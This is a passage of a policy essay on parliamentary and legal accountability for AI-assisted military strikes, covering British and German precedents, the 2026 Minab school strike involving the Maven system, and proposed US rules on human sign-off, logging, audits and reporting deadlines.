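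The defence secretary was more forthcoming about his own powers, telling members that in law only he could authorise military force and that even the prime minister could not. Pilots supporting troops in a ground battle could act within rules he had set, but a planned attack on a particular building or depot in Iraq needed specific approval from him or one of his junior ministers. He could put a time limit on an approval, after which the case had to come back. Under those arrangements, a planned British strike on the warehouse would probably have gone to a minister, who would have read much the same file as the officer.

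Members spent much of the session asking who decides at the last moment whether civilians are too close. Harriet Harman, the chair, suggested that Fallon approved the person to be targeted and officers judged the circumstances. He rejected this several times, saying he had to be satisfied that the strike was proportionate. But he also explained that officers chose the precise timing and had to pull back if they might exceed the limits he had set. In effect, the minister approves a description of the target and a limit on the harm, and officers check whether the situation still fits both. If the description was wrong from the start, officers may not detect the error.

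Karen Buck, a Labour member, asked how anyone checked whether such decisions had been correct. Fallon replied that the RAF assesses every planned strike afterwards to see whether it hit the target and had the intended effect. Buck pointed out that hitting the target does not show that the grounds for choosing it were sound. The warehouse strike might well count as a success by the RAF's measure.

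Fallon then referred Buck to the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians who can see secret material and were examining the case. Buck asked what would happen if the committee found that the intelligence did not justify the strike. "That is hypothetical," he said, and when she pressed him he said he could not help her. The committee reported in April 2017 that Khan had posed a very serious threat. But the government had refused to show it the papers ministers had when they made the decision, so it could not assure Parliament that it had the full facts.

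Jenna Corderoy, a journalist, and Rights Watch (UK), a campaign group, made freedom of information requests about the legal advice behind the strike. In December 2017 the Upper Tribunal dismissed their appeals. It accepted that general legal reasoning could be separated from secret intelligence, so the absolute exemption for material about the security services did not cover it. But it decided that the public interest in keeping legal advice confidential outweighed the public interest in disclosure, and that people could debate the law properly without seeing the advice.

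The tribunal did criticise the Information Commissioner, who enforces the freedom of information law. She had not read the advice before accepting the government's assurance that it was exempt. The judges called this unfair because it effectively let the departments decide a challenge to their own position. A committee would make a similar mistake if it accepted a ministry's assurance that its targeting software was reliable, without seeing the test results.

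### What the Lords committee asked for

A House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems published *Proceed with Caution* in December 2023. The report mainly covered autonomous weapons, but several of its requests concerned what Parliament needs to know. The UK Government answered them two months later in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024).

| The committee's request | The government's reply |
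|---|---|
| Adopt working definitions of fully and partially autonomous weapons | No, because others might use a definition to argue for a ban |
| Publish annual spending on AI in defence | Authoritative figures are "extremely challenging", but the ministry is looking at options |
| Show Parliament an effective system of legal reviews for AI weapons, with thresholds for a new review | A description of the existing system, in which "material changes" would justify a new review |
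| Publish the ethics panel's membership, terms of reference, agendas and minutes | Yes to all but the agendas, which the reply does not mention |
| Help to agree an international instrument on autonomous weapons quickly | Existing humanitarian law is effective, and Britain will keep taking part in the talks |
| Give Parliament enough time and information, and do not use secrecy to "sidestep accountability" | The ministry will share "suitable information" through "appropriate mechanisms" |

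The government had a fair point about spending, because AI is often a small part of a larger system, and separating its cost from that of an aircraft or a radar would involve a lot of guesswork. Its refusal to define autonomous weapons is harder to defend from Parliament's point of view. Without an agreed definition, the ministry can use whichever one suits it when a member asks how many such weapons Britain has.

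The last reply matters most for strikes. It calls parliamentary accountability "of paramount importance" and cites private briefings the committee had received. But it leaves the ministry to judge what information is suitable and which mechanism is appropriate. The ministry had roughly the same discretion when Fallon declined to answer Harman's committee.

Both sides agreed that accountability cannot pass to a machine. According to the reply, the ministry assigns accountability through the chain of command, rules of engagement and its other governance arrangements. This rules out blaming the software, but it does not solve the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of identifying who is responsible when many people contribute to a decision.

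British policy has since changed on one point. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told Parliament that Britain had joined the consensus on preparing an international document on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. States have yet to decide whether the document will be binding.

Members can also put questions in writing, and ministers must reply. In October 2026 Stuart Anderson, a Conservative, asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), lists a UN resolution, a series of international conferences and work with NATO. It mentions no rule that Britain wants others to accept, though the question was broad. A member who asked whether software had nominated any target that British forces struck in a given month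 would get either a fact or, at least, a refusal on the record.

### The resignation after Kunduz

In Germany, people lost their jobs over the air strike on tankers that Colonel Georg Klein ordered near Kunduz. American aircraft carried it out on 4 September 2009, and estimates of the dead range from about 90 to more than 140, many of them civilians. Two days later the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said that, according to his information, only Taliban fighters had died.

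German military police had meanwhile found signs of civilian casualties and reported them to the ministry. The newspaper *Bild* revealed this on 26 November. By then, Jung had become labour minister after a general election. He told the Bundestag, the German parliament, that he had agreed to forward the report to NATO without knowing its exact contents. The same day, his successor as defence minister, Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, removed the head of the armed forces and a senior civil servant for withholding information. Jung resigned from the cabinet on 27 November.

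Unlike Harman's committee, the Bundestag's defence committee can turn itself into a committee of inquiry, with powers to call witnesses and demand documents, and it must do so if a quarter of its members ask. The opposition can therefore usually start an inquiry even if the government's own members don't want one. The Kunduz inquiry questioned Jung, Guttenberg and the officials Guttenberg had dismissed, and reported in 2011. Guttenberg had already had to correct himself in public, calling the strike militarily inappropriate a month after he had called it appropriate.

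Jung lost office over how he had handled information, while Klein later became a general. In the Dutch controversy, most criticism of Hennis likewise concerned what she had told parliament. Parliaments seem more willing to punish a minister for misleading them than for a mistaken strike. One reason may be that members can check a minister's statement against a document, whereas judging a targeting decision requires secret intelligence and some expertise.

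This is useful for strikes that involve software, because members do not have to understand a model to see that a minister described its output wrongly. Jung's case also discourages ministers from leaving reports unread. But a minister who says very little, and is accurate, has little to fear from this kind of accountability.

### Whether the public excuses leaders who follow a machine

A minister also answers to voters, who might be more forgiving if a computer had recommended the target. Few good experiments have tested this, and their results conflict.

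*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) presented people in the United States, Japan and Germany with Robert Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the machine morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. This should worry anyone who thinks leaders should answer for the weapons they field. But the machine in the example acts by itself, so the result may not apply to a system whose recommendation a person accepts.

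Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested something closer to decision support in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-Makers*, which asked Americans about judges who received advice from an algorithm. Overall, respondents did not blame a judge less for following the algorithm, and blame did not differ significantly between algorithmic advice and advice from other sources. Respondents who thought the judge was abdicating responsibility by agreeing with the algorithm assigned more blame.

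Neither experiment involved a minister or a real strike, and people may judge deaths in a distant war quite differently from a court case at home. The study of judges is probably the better guide to decision support, since a human made the final choice. If so, "the software recommended it" would be a poor excuse for a minister. The excuse might work better if armed forces moved from approving each strike to monitoring strikes that software starts, because the machine would then be more like the one in Sparrow's example.

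Opinion surveys on military AI measure support rather than blame, but they suggest where political pressure might come from. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analysed a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including Britain, Germany and the United States. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Otherwise people made few distinctions between military uses of AI, and those who saw AI in general as beneficial were more likely to support them. Ministers would therefore probably meet public resistance if they proposed to remove humans from strikes, but might not if they gave the approving officer faster software and less time.

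## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that this happened at about 10:45 a.m. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) states that about 260 pupils were there. The school building stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been part of the base.

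There is no agreed death toll. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people died, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press account, cites Iranian state media's figure of 168 deaths, most of them children. Drop Site News, an investigative outlet whose reporters interviewed teachers, parents and first responders, found that at least 156 people died, including 120 children and 26 teachers (WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) carried an interview about its work). Bloomberg reported more than 150 deaths, at least 123 of them children, in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

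The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Just Security describes video of a Tomahawk hitting the base next door on the same day and missile fragments that experts found consistent with Tomahawks. No other country in the war is known to use them.

Almost everything else about the cause comes from leaks. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the Pentagon began an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the Pentagon has not published the findings. Anonymous officials described parts of them to the New York Times in March, CNN in July and Bloomberg in September. The accounts mostly agree, but they may share sources, and the officials may want to shift blame to another part of the Pentagon.

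### The database entry and the analyst's note

The error began in the records of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, which listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. By 2016 a wall separated the school from the base, according to a New Lines Magazine investigation cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, summarizing Bloomberg's investigation, reports that satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted buildings, a football field and markings for children's activities. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, still took its coordinates from the DIA's data.

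The DIA could have prevented this by correcting the entry at any time over about ten years. This account comes from a leak, but it is the best supported part of the story because several outlets obtained it separately and anyone can check it against commercial satellite images.

Targeting staff reportedly used images about seven years old that did not show the school. But commercial pictures from around 2019, when those images would have been taken, already showed the football field. The images may have been older than reported, or perhaps nobody recognised what was in them. Newer pictures would have fixed the first problem but not necessarily the second.

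In a letter of 13 July, twenty-five Democratic senators described reports, which they qualified with "if accurate", that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The analyst reportedly recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the database staff used to develop targets. Staff reportedly reviewed the site several more times in later years, but the database still did not change.

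The analyst's supervisors could have passed the note on by hand, but a lasting fix would have required the Pentagon's leadership, or the officials who approved the two systems, to make the systems' owners connect them. No officer checking the file in February 2026 could have known that the note existed.

### The warnings and the pace

The most serious allegation, which is also among the least confirmed, is that officials bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) attributes the allegation to three sources who spoke to CNN. The senators' letter adds that, in this account, the reason was "expediency". If the allegation is true, Central Command's targeting officers could have stopped the strike by re-verifying the intelligence,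 and any senior officer who allowed them to skip that check could have stopped it by requiring one.

This doesn't fit easily with officials' later statement to Bloomberg that some staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag out-of-date intelligence. People who had dismissed such a warning are unlikely to have assumed that its absence meant the data were good. Both accounts could be right if the warnings came from a different program, or if one group saw them and another relied on Maven, but there isn't enough public information to tell which.

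American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In April, the White House put the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total. In a leaked account, officials told Bloomberg that when negotiations with Iran collapsed, staff had only days to assess and approve the opening targets (The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026)). Maven helped cut much of the work on each target list from hours to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

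The president, who ordered an overwhelming opening assault, could have relieved this pressure. So could the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, or Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, by asking for more time or a shorter target list. The senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Surprise is a military reason to hit as much as possible on the first day, but it is a weaker reason to hit a building whose file nobody had checked recently, since the building would still have been there a week later.

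### The people who reviewed the target

Officials told Bloomberg that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the proposed target, and that their confidence that it was military stayed high. Any of them could have asked for a current picture. They seem to have relied on the same mistaken premise, so each extra review added little. A referral threshold based on expected civilian deaths would not have helped either, because the file listed the building as military. The published accounts do not identify who approved the target.

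The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September that American forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The leaked American accounts do not mention a commander, so this remains unconfirmed. If the mission is right, the reviewers had a second reason to attack besides the old label, and somebody senior may have paid more attention to the strike than the leaks suggest.

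Wes Bryant, who until last year advised the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence on targeting, told The Intercept that old imagery is common but only a starting point. Targeting staff are supposed to corroborate it with other intelligence and observe the site and the civilians around it as close to the time of attack as possible.

Central Command also had a team to map the civilians around targets and suggest ways to attack that would endanger them less. Bloomberg's sources said that the Pentagon had cut it from ten people to one and that no member reviewed the Minab site. One person could hardly have read a thousand files in the few days available. No one can know whether a full team would have found the school, but it would have been looking for civilians, which nobody else in the process seems to have been doing at Minab.

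The defence secretary's own responsibility is clearest for the staffing of civilian checks, because Hegseth could decide how many people did that work without seeing a target file. The Intercept describes his year-long effort to gut the programmes that reduced civilian casualties, and ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported their dismantling before the war from interviews with mostly anonymous officials. In May the inspector general found that a data platform on civilian harm had lost its funding. That finding is official, but it concerns the department's ability to track harm in general and does not establish why the school building was on the target list.

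### What part AI played

No published finding shows that Maven or Claude caused the error. American forces reportedly used both in the campaign, but accounts of Claude's role conflict. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One (2026) also cautioned that Claude is one part of a larger system.

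In March, officials told the New York Times that the error was probably human and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* took the same view. By September, officials involved in the inquiry were telling Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI had contributed, because some Central Command staff trusted Maven to catch stale or inconsistent intelligence (Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*).

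These versions are compatible, since trusting software to do a check it does not do is a human error. The later one probably deserves more weight because, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated targeting data blamed for strike on Iranian school*, investigators in March did not yet fully understand how the bad data had reached Central Command. But the September version still consists of anonymous descriptions of an unpublished inquiry.

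Palantir, which built Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed Maven had caused the mistake. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users can come to expect more of a system than the contract promises. Whoever approved Maven for targeting could have addressed this by telling staff in writing which checks the system did not do. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with them said they had already found some anomalies. If so, Maven may have contained other faulty entries besides the one for Minab.

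The leaks leave at least three possibilities open. Maven may have proposed the school as a target, based on the old database entry. It may have displayed and ranked a target that staff had already taken from the database. Or it may have had no influence on the choice, and done harm only because people skipped checks they thought it was making. The September leaks mainly concern the skipped checks, which could have happened in any of the three cases.

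Who has to answer for the strike depends on how the school became a target. If Maven proposed it, the officials who approved and configured the software have to explain why it accepted such an old record. If staff took the school from the database, the DIA and Central Command have to explain that. If nobody can establish which of these happened, Palantir can blame the government's data, the data's owners can blame the officers who should have verified it, and the officers can blame the software they thought was verifying it. A defence secretary could then truthfully tell Congress that the cause was unclear. Accountability would fail even if the software did not cause the error, because nobody could rule it out, and the Pentagon might spend years repairing Maven when the fault lay in the DIA's records.

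To reconstruct the recommendation, investigators need to know where the nomination came from, which images each reviewer saw and how old they were, what warnings appeared, and who dismissed them. Software can log all of this even when nobody can explain why a model produced a particular score. Marta Bo notes in her analysis for the Asser Institute that tools for such logging already exist.

Secrecy has so far been a bigger obstacle to accountability for the Minab strike than the opacity of AI. Judging by the leaks, investigators traced a seven-year-old note, the later reviews and the staffing cuts, but Congress and the public have not seen their findings.

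### Bo's legal questions

Bo published her analysis on 24 March, less than four weeks after the strike. She asked whether a mistake would rule out criminal responsibility, whether AI had misidentified the school, and whether AI would change the legal analysis. She relied on New York Times reporting to address the possible misidentification, and thought Claude was unlikely to have been the primary cause. The September leaks do not contradict her, but they make Maven's role look less negligible.

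On the first question, she wrote that a gross failure to verify a target is not itself a war crime but can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Because recent satellite pictures unmistakably showed a school, she thought it would be hard to deny that the targeting staff had intended an attack on civilians or an indiscriminate attack, or had consciously accepted the risk of one.

That inference seems too strong for most of the people involved, given what has leaked since. The school was obvious to anyone with a recent picture, but the reviewers reportedly had old ones and were confident in them. On that evidence, they were careless, perhaps extremely so, but unaware of the danger. The analyst who spotted the school in 2019 knew much more, but there is no sign that this person was involved in the strike.

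Anyone who bypassed the warnings is in a worse position, because they knew the intelligence was old. A prosecutor would still have to ask whether the warning concerned this site or was a routine notice attached to hundreds of entries, and how often such entries turned out to be wrong. An officer who skipped a check on a file with a specific warning may have been reckless, but it is doubtful whether even that would be enough for a conviction under the general criminal law on mistakes.

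The UN mission went further than Bo and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by accident during the attack on the base. It considered the failures reckless rather than merely negligent, because the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object." However, the reported finding attributes this awareness to a country, and a court trying an officer would have to find that the officer was personally aware of the risk.

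The mission's report is not binding. The US State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, and a White House spokeswoman accused the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, of spouting "unserious nonsense". The charge of bias is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) relates that the report also accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity against its own people.

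The case against the United States is much stronger than the case against any individual, because it depends on whether American forces did everything feasible to verify the target. A government analyst had already correctly identified the site, current satellite images would have confirmed the finding, and the government had spent weeks planning the war. Human Rights Watch concluded in March, before most of these details were public, that the United States had violated its duty to verify the target and owed full reparation.

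On the third question, Bo argues that AI would make the inquiry harder and could add another breach. She writes that platforms like Maven let planners choose the datasets they use, flag how recent the data are and prompt further checks. If planners failed to set this up properly, that would itself violate the duty to take precautions. Palantir reportedly added checks on underlying intelligence only after the strike, which complicates her argument. If Maven lacked a suitable warning in February, some of the fault shifts from the officer who configured it to the officials who approved it for targeting without that warning.

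### Hegseth's answers and the missing report

On 7 March President Trump told reporters, without evidence, that the strike "was done by Iran". Hegseth, standing beside him, said the matter was under investigation. Asked about the strike on the television programme *60 Minutes* the next day, Hegseth replied, "we’re still investigating, and that’s where I’ll leave it today", and added that American forces never target civilians. Bloomberg's sources said some Pentagon staff had known within hours of the strike that the United States was responsible, though there is no public evidence that Hegseth was among them. His office referred questions about AI to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the investigation.

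As far as outsiders can tell, Hegseth's statements about the investigation were accurate, so he avoided the kind of false statement that ended Franz Josef Jung's career in Germany. The investigation also gave him a reason to say nothing more.

On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats wrote to ask whether the Pentagon had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, an article reposted by Argentina's defence university (UNDEF), quotes the letter. Investigators reportedly submitted their findings in April, and senior Pentagon officials then began reviewing them. The senators who wrote in July demanded the complete investigation, an unclassified version for the public, a plan to prevent a repeat and a briefing, all by 20 July. The Pentagon did not publish the report by that date.

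Trump had meanwhile changed his account. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* quotes him telling reporters in June, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty." But his administration has not directly accepted responsibility, and in October Drop Site's Jeremy Scahill told NPR that it had announced no compensation for the families.

That month Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until at least after the November midterm elections. Officials said it had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the investigation was ongoing. The completion date matters because the House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. If the Pentagon decides when an investigation is complete, it also decides when the 30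 days begin. The Senate's draft contains similar language, and negotiators were still working on a joint text in October.

On 10 November, a week after the elections, the House voted 211 to 204 to send a resolution impeaching Hegseth to a committee, which in effect killed it (CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*). Thomas Massie, the Republican who proposed it, had included Minab in a charge that Hegseth dismantled the system for limiting civilian casualties. The other charges ranged from the legality of the war to the capture of Venezuela's president. Massie had wanted a separate vote on each of the eight charges, according to Hindustan Times' *Hegseth Survives Impeachment Effort in House*. Those votes were never held, so the result shows very little about what members thought of the strike.

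Hegseth dismissed the charges as policy disagreements. One of his defenders, the Republican Warren Davidson, argued that making Hegseth a scapegoat would let Congress and the president avoid their responsibility. Davidson's argument is reasonable for the pace of the first day, which the president set, but weaker for the staff who were supposed to look for civilians.

The Pentagon did share a report on another attack from the same weekend. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. In mid-November the Army briefed at least three of their families on a heavily redacted investigation of nearly 400 pages, and one of the meetings lasted about three hours (CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*). Some relatives were frustrated by what they saw as a lack of accountability. A report on targeting may contain more secrets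 than one on air defence, but the Army was evidently able to redact the Kuwait report and share it with families.

At the start of December there was no sign that the Pentagon had released the Minab report. In January, Democrats take control of both houses of Congress and the committees that can subpoena the report.

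## Proposed rules and what each would fix

The simplest proposal for AI-assisted strikes is that an accountable minister or senior officer should personally review decisions with high consequences. Four American bills from 2026 come close to it, in different words:

- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill is the closest. It would require senior Pentagon leaders to sign off "high-consequence" uses of AI in advance and notify Congress, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. These uses include lethal targeting, nuclear weapons, cyber operations and domestic surveillance.
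- Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would require a clear chain of command with "a designated human commander" who has ultimate discretion over the use of force, as Senator Schiff's office's *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026) puts it.
- Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would prohibit autonomous lethal force unless the defence secretary personally signed a written waiver, a power the secretary could not delegate. Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) summarises it.
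- A bipartisan House bill from Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs would require human oversight or approval of lethal force. Commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

The sign-off in Gillibrand's bill seems to apply to a type of use, such as letting software rank targets, so it is a form of system approval. The commander in Schiff's bill decides on the use of force itself but could be a fairly junior officer. None of the four bills appears to require a political head to decide on each dangerous strike, as Britain did for planned strikes in Iraq when Michael Fallon was defence secretary.

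The bills also differ in how well they cover decision support. The official title of the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* refers to "autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems", which may not cover a program that only ranks targets. The House bill refers to AI-generated targets, which fits such a program much better.

Judging by Hawija, Minab and the warehouse example, new rules would have to deal with at least five failures:

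- The file describes the building wrongly, so the estimate of civilian deaths stays below the referral threshold.
- Approvers have more files than they can examine.
- Every reviewer relies on the same information.
- Investigators cannot establish what the software recommended or what the approver saw.
- Somebody knows the facts, but nobody has to give them to parliament or the public.

Ministerial review would mainly help with the last of these, because it would identify a politician who saw the file and chose to go ahead. It would not correct errors in the file, and it would lengthen the queue.

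A minister can contribute more to deciding whether a lawful strike is wise. According to War on the Rocks, in British targeting doctrine a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, while a policy adviser considers whether they should. In its example, a commander responsible for many coalition deaths is in a compound near an important cultural site. Intelligence has identified him correctly and the expected civilian harm is acceptable, but he is also in secret ceasefire talks, which killing him would almost certainly end. A targeting officer might not know about the talks, and under a threshold based only on civilian deaths, the case would not go to anyone who did.

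### A named approver with independent grounds

The House bill's verification rule directly addresses the lack of independent information, but "a non-AI source" is a weak test of independence. At Minab, the Defense Intelligence Agency's database was a non-AI source in the ordinary sense, so a commander could apparently have complied with the rule by checking the software's output against the same database entry that caused the error.

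A better rule would require checking each target against a source that is independent of the record the software used and recent enough to show the building's current use. In the earlier example of 1,000 targets, including 10 misrecorded civilian buildings, rechecking the database would catch none of the 10 errors. If recent video reveals the civilians in eight cases out of ten, two of those buildings would remain on the list.

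This would take a lot of surveillance. Watching 1,000 buildings for 30 minutes each would take 500 hours of drone time, or 25 hours with 20 drones. Drones may also be unable to fly over a well-defended country at the start of a war. But a recent satellite picture would be enough for some buildings, reportedly including the Minab school, and staff can check fixed sites before a war begins.

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, published an article with draft procedures that a unit could adopt without waiting for a new law. The article begins with an officer who receives a recommendation from an ally's software, with a confidence score of 0.94. The officer has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal adviser has 30 seconds to advise. The officer authorises the strike and it goes well, but the officer has to invent the procedure on the spot.

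In The Cove's first draft procedure, the operator reads out the recommendation, confidence score, model and origin of the data, and the commander acknowledges each one. This would make it harder to overlook a warning about the data, but reading out "0.94" does not help anyone tell whether the score is right. The legal adviser's five questions are more useful. The first is whether the target is lawful on the evidence the unit holds "independent of the AI". The last is what the commander would ask if there were ten more seconds, which puts any remaining doubt on record before the strike.

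Another procedure would require a second authority to approve AI-recommended strikes above a set level of expected harm, and any strike that an ally's software recommended. The condition about allies improves on a casualty threshold because it depends on the recommendation's source, so it would still apply if the file wrongly described a school as a barracks. But the second authority also needs information the first did not have, or both will probably make the same mistake.

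### Preserving what the software recommended

Blaming the right person after a mistaken strike requires a record of what each person saw. War on the Rocks cites the 2021 US review of a mistaken strike in Kabul, which reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. If nobody can follow how an AI system came to nominate a target, the armed forces cannot learn from the mistake in the same way.

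A useful log would preserve the recommendation as it appeared on the screen, the data behind it, the model version, any warnings, and who dismissed them. Suppliers update their software, so running the current model on the old data may not reproduce what the officer was shown. A log like this could settle what part Maven played at Minab.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious version for autonomous software agents in general. A registry would tie each agent to one or more legally responsible persons, and a machine-readable legal instrument would govern what the agent could do while running. The paper criticises existing logs because they can show that a system had permission to act, but not who was legally responsible for it or whether that permission was valid. The same criticism applies to targeting. The paper lists empirical testing of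 its design among the open questions.

A log would not have corrected the database at Minab before the missiles hit. Officers might check more carefully if they know someone will read the log, but its main benefit comes after the strike, and only if the record survives. Someone outside the unit that carried out the strike should therefore keep a copy.

### Slower approvals and random audits

War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That is correct if one person or board makes every decision in turn. If seven officers are on duty at any time and share the files, each has about ten minutes per file.

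A rule could limit each officer to six approvals an hour. Approving 1,000 strikes a day would then take 21 officers, each working an eight-hour shift. To double the number of strikes, a commander would have to find another 21 qualified approvers or wait. The rule would need an exemption for troops under attack.

None of the four bills is known to set such a number. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a similar principle, that the speed and scale of these systems stay within "the cognitive capacities of users". An hourly limit would turn this principle into a rule that an inspector can check. On its own, the limit would guarantee the officer ten minutes with each file, but it wouldn't ensure that the file is correct.

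Random audits could find errors that nobody suspects. Suppose auditors pick 100 of the 1,000 files at random before the strikes and check each building using new images. On average they would find one of the 10 misrecorded buildings, and they would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. They could do better by also checking the files most likely to be wrong. If eight of the errors were in the 100 oldest files, checking those could find all eight. Some of the audit should still be random, since the worst errors may be in files that look reliable.

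Auditing strikes afterwards measures the error rate, though it cannot save those buildings. If auditors checked 300 strikes at random from a large campaign and found no mistakes, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the campaign's strikes were mistaken. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of finding no mistakes would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. Britain could then check whether the absence of credible civilian harm allegations means that its precautions work.

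### Investigations and reports with deadlines

Congress has been considering a deadline for the Minab report, but the House's draft sets it at 30 days after the Pentagon completes its investigation. A stronger rule would count from the strike, or from the first credible allegation if that came later. With a limit of 90 days from the strike, the Minab report would have been due on 29 May 2026. Investigators who needed longer could publish what they had established and explain the delay.

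Investigators should also be independent of the people who chose the target, approved the software and ran the campaign. At Minab, that would prevent much of the Pentagon's leadership from deciding when the report was finished. An outside inspector with access to secret material could investigate and publish a version of the report that omits it. The deadline would not by itself produce compensation or a resignation, but the minister could no longer postpone every answer because the inquiry was unfinished.

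Regular reports would help parliament oversee software that works badly without causing a widely known disaster. According to Just Security, Maven helped with targeting in the 2019 operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The public learned this only in March 2026, from a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. Congress could have learned years earlier, through an annual report, that the system was in use for targeting, without the report describing a particular operation.

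The most useful figures would be how many targets software nominated, how many strikes auditors checked, how many of those were mistaken, and how many civilian harm allegations remain open. Slotkin's bill includes five-day unclassified notifications with classified annexes, though Congress.wiki warns that the annexes could hide important details. That risk is smaller if the law lists the figures that must be public.

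### Why campaigners want a statute

The Pentagon already has a directive on human judgement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns on AI policy, objects in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the directive does not define "human judgment" and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. The group wants Congress to put stronger rules into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law on defence policy.

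Responsible Statecraft reported that Gillibrand planned to propose parts of her bill as an amendment to this law. A critic of the Pentagon's position told the site that it was misleading to suggest her bill would "prohibit" military AI. NOTUS's description of the bill supports the critic, since it would allow even high-consequence uses if senior leaders approved them.

According to Just Security, five senators put forward military AI bills in May and June 2026, and the bills differed substantially in scope and approach. The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote its own provisions on AI and autonomous weapons into the draft National Defense Authorization Act. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee left out Senator Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons.

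A statute would be harder to change than a directive, and Congress can refuse money to a department that ignores the law. But even in a statute, a vague requirement such as "human oversight" would do little for the families in the warehouse if an officer could satisfy it by reading the file for 20 seconds.

### A moratorium on AI targeting

Human Rights Watch goes further and wants states to immediately stop using any AI "as the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would last until states exclude unlawfully gathered or unreliable data, keep meaningful human control, ensure that people deliberate over the use of force, and make the systems predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch also wants immediate transparency about the part AI already plays.

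Human Rights Watch's argument centres on testing. Attackers must be able to anticipate the effects of the methods they use, and the organisation thinks armed forces are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it. It adds that data from one war may not reliably predict how a system will perform in another, and that withdrawing a faulty system later is not an adequate safeguard when people are already dying.

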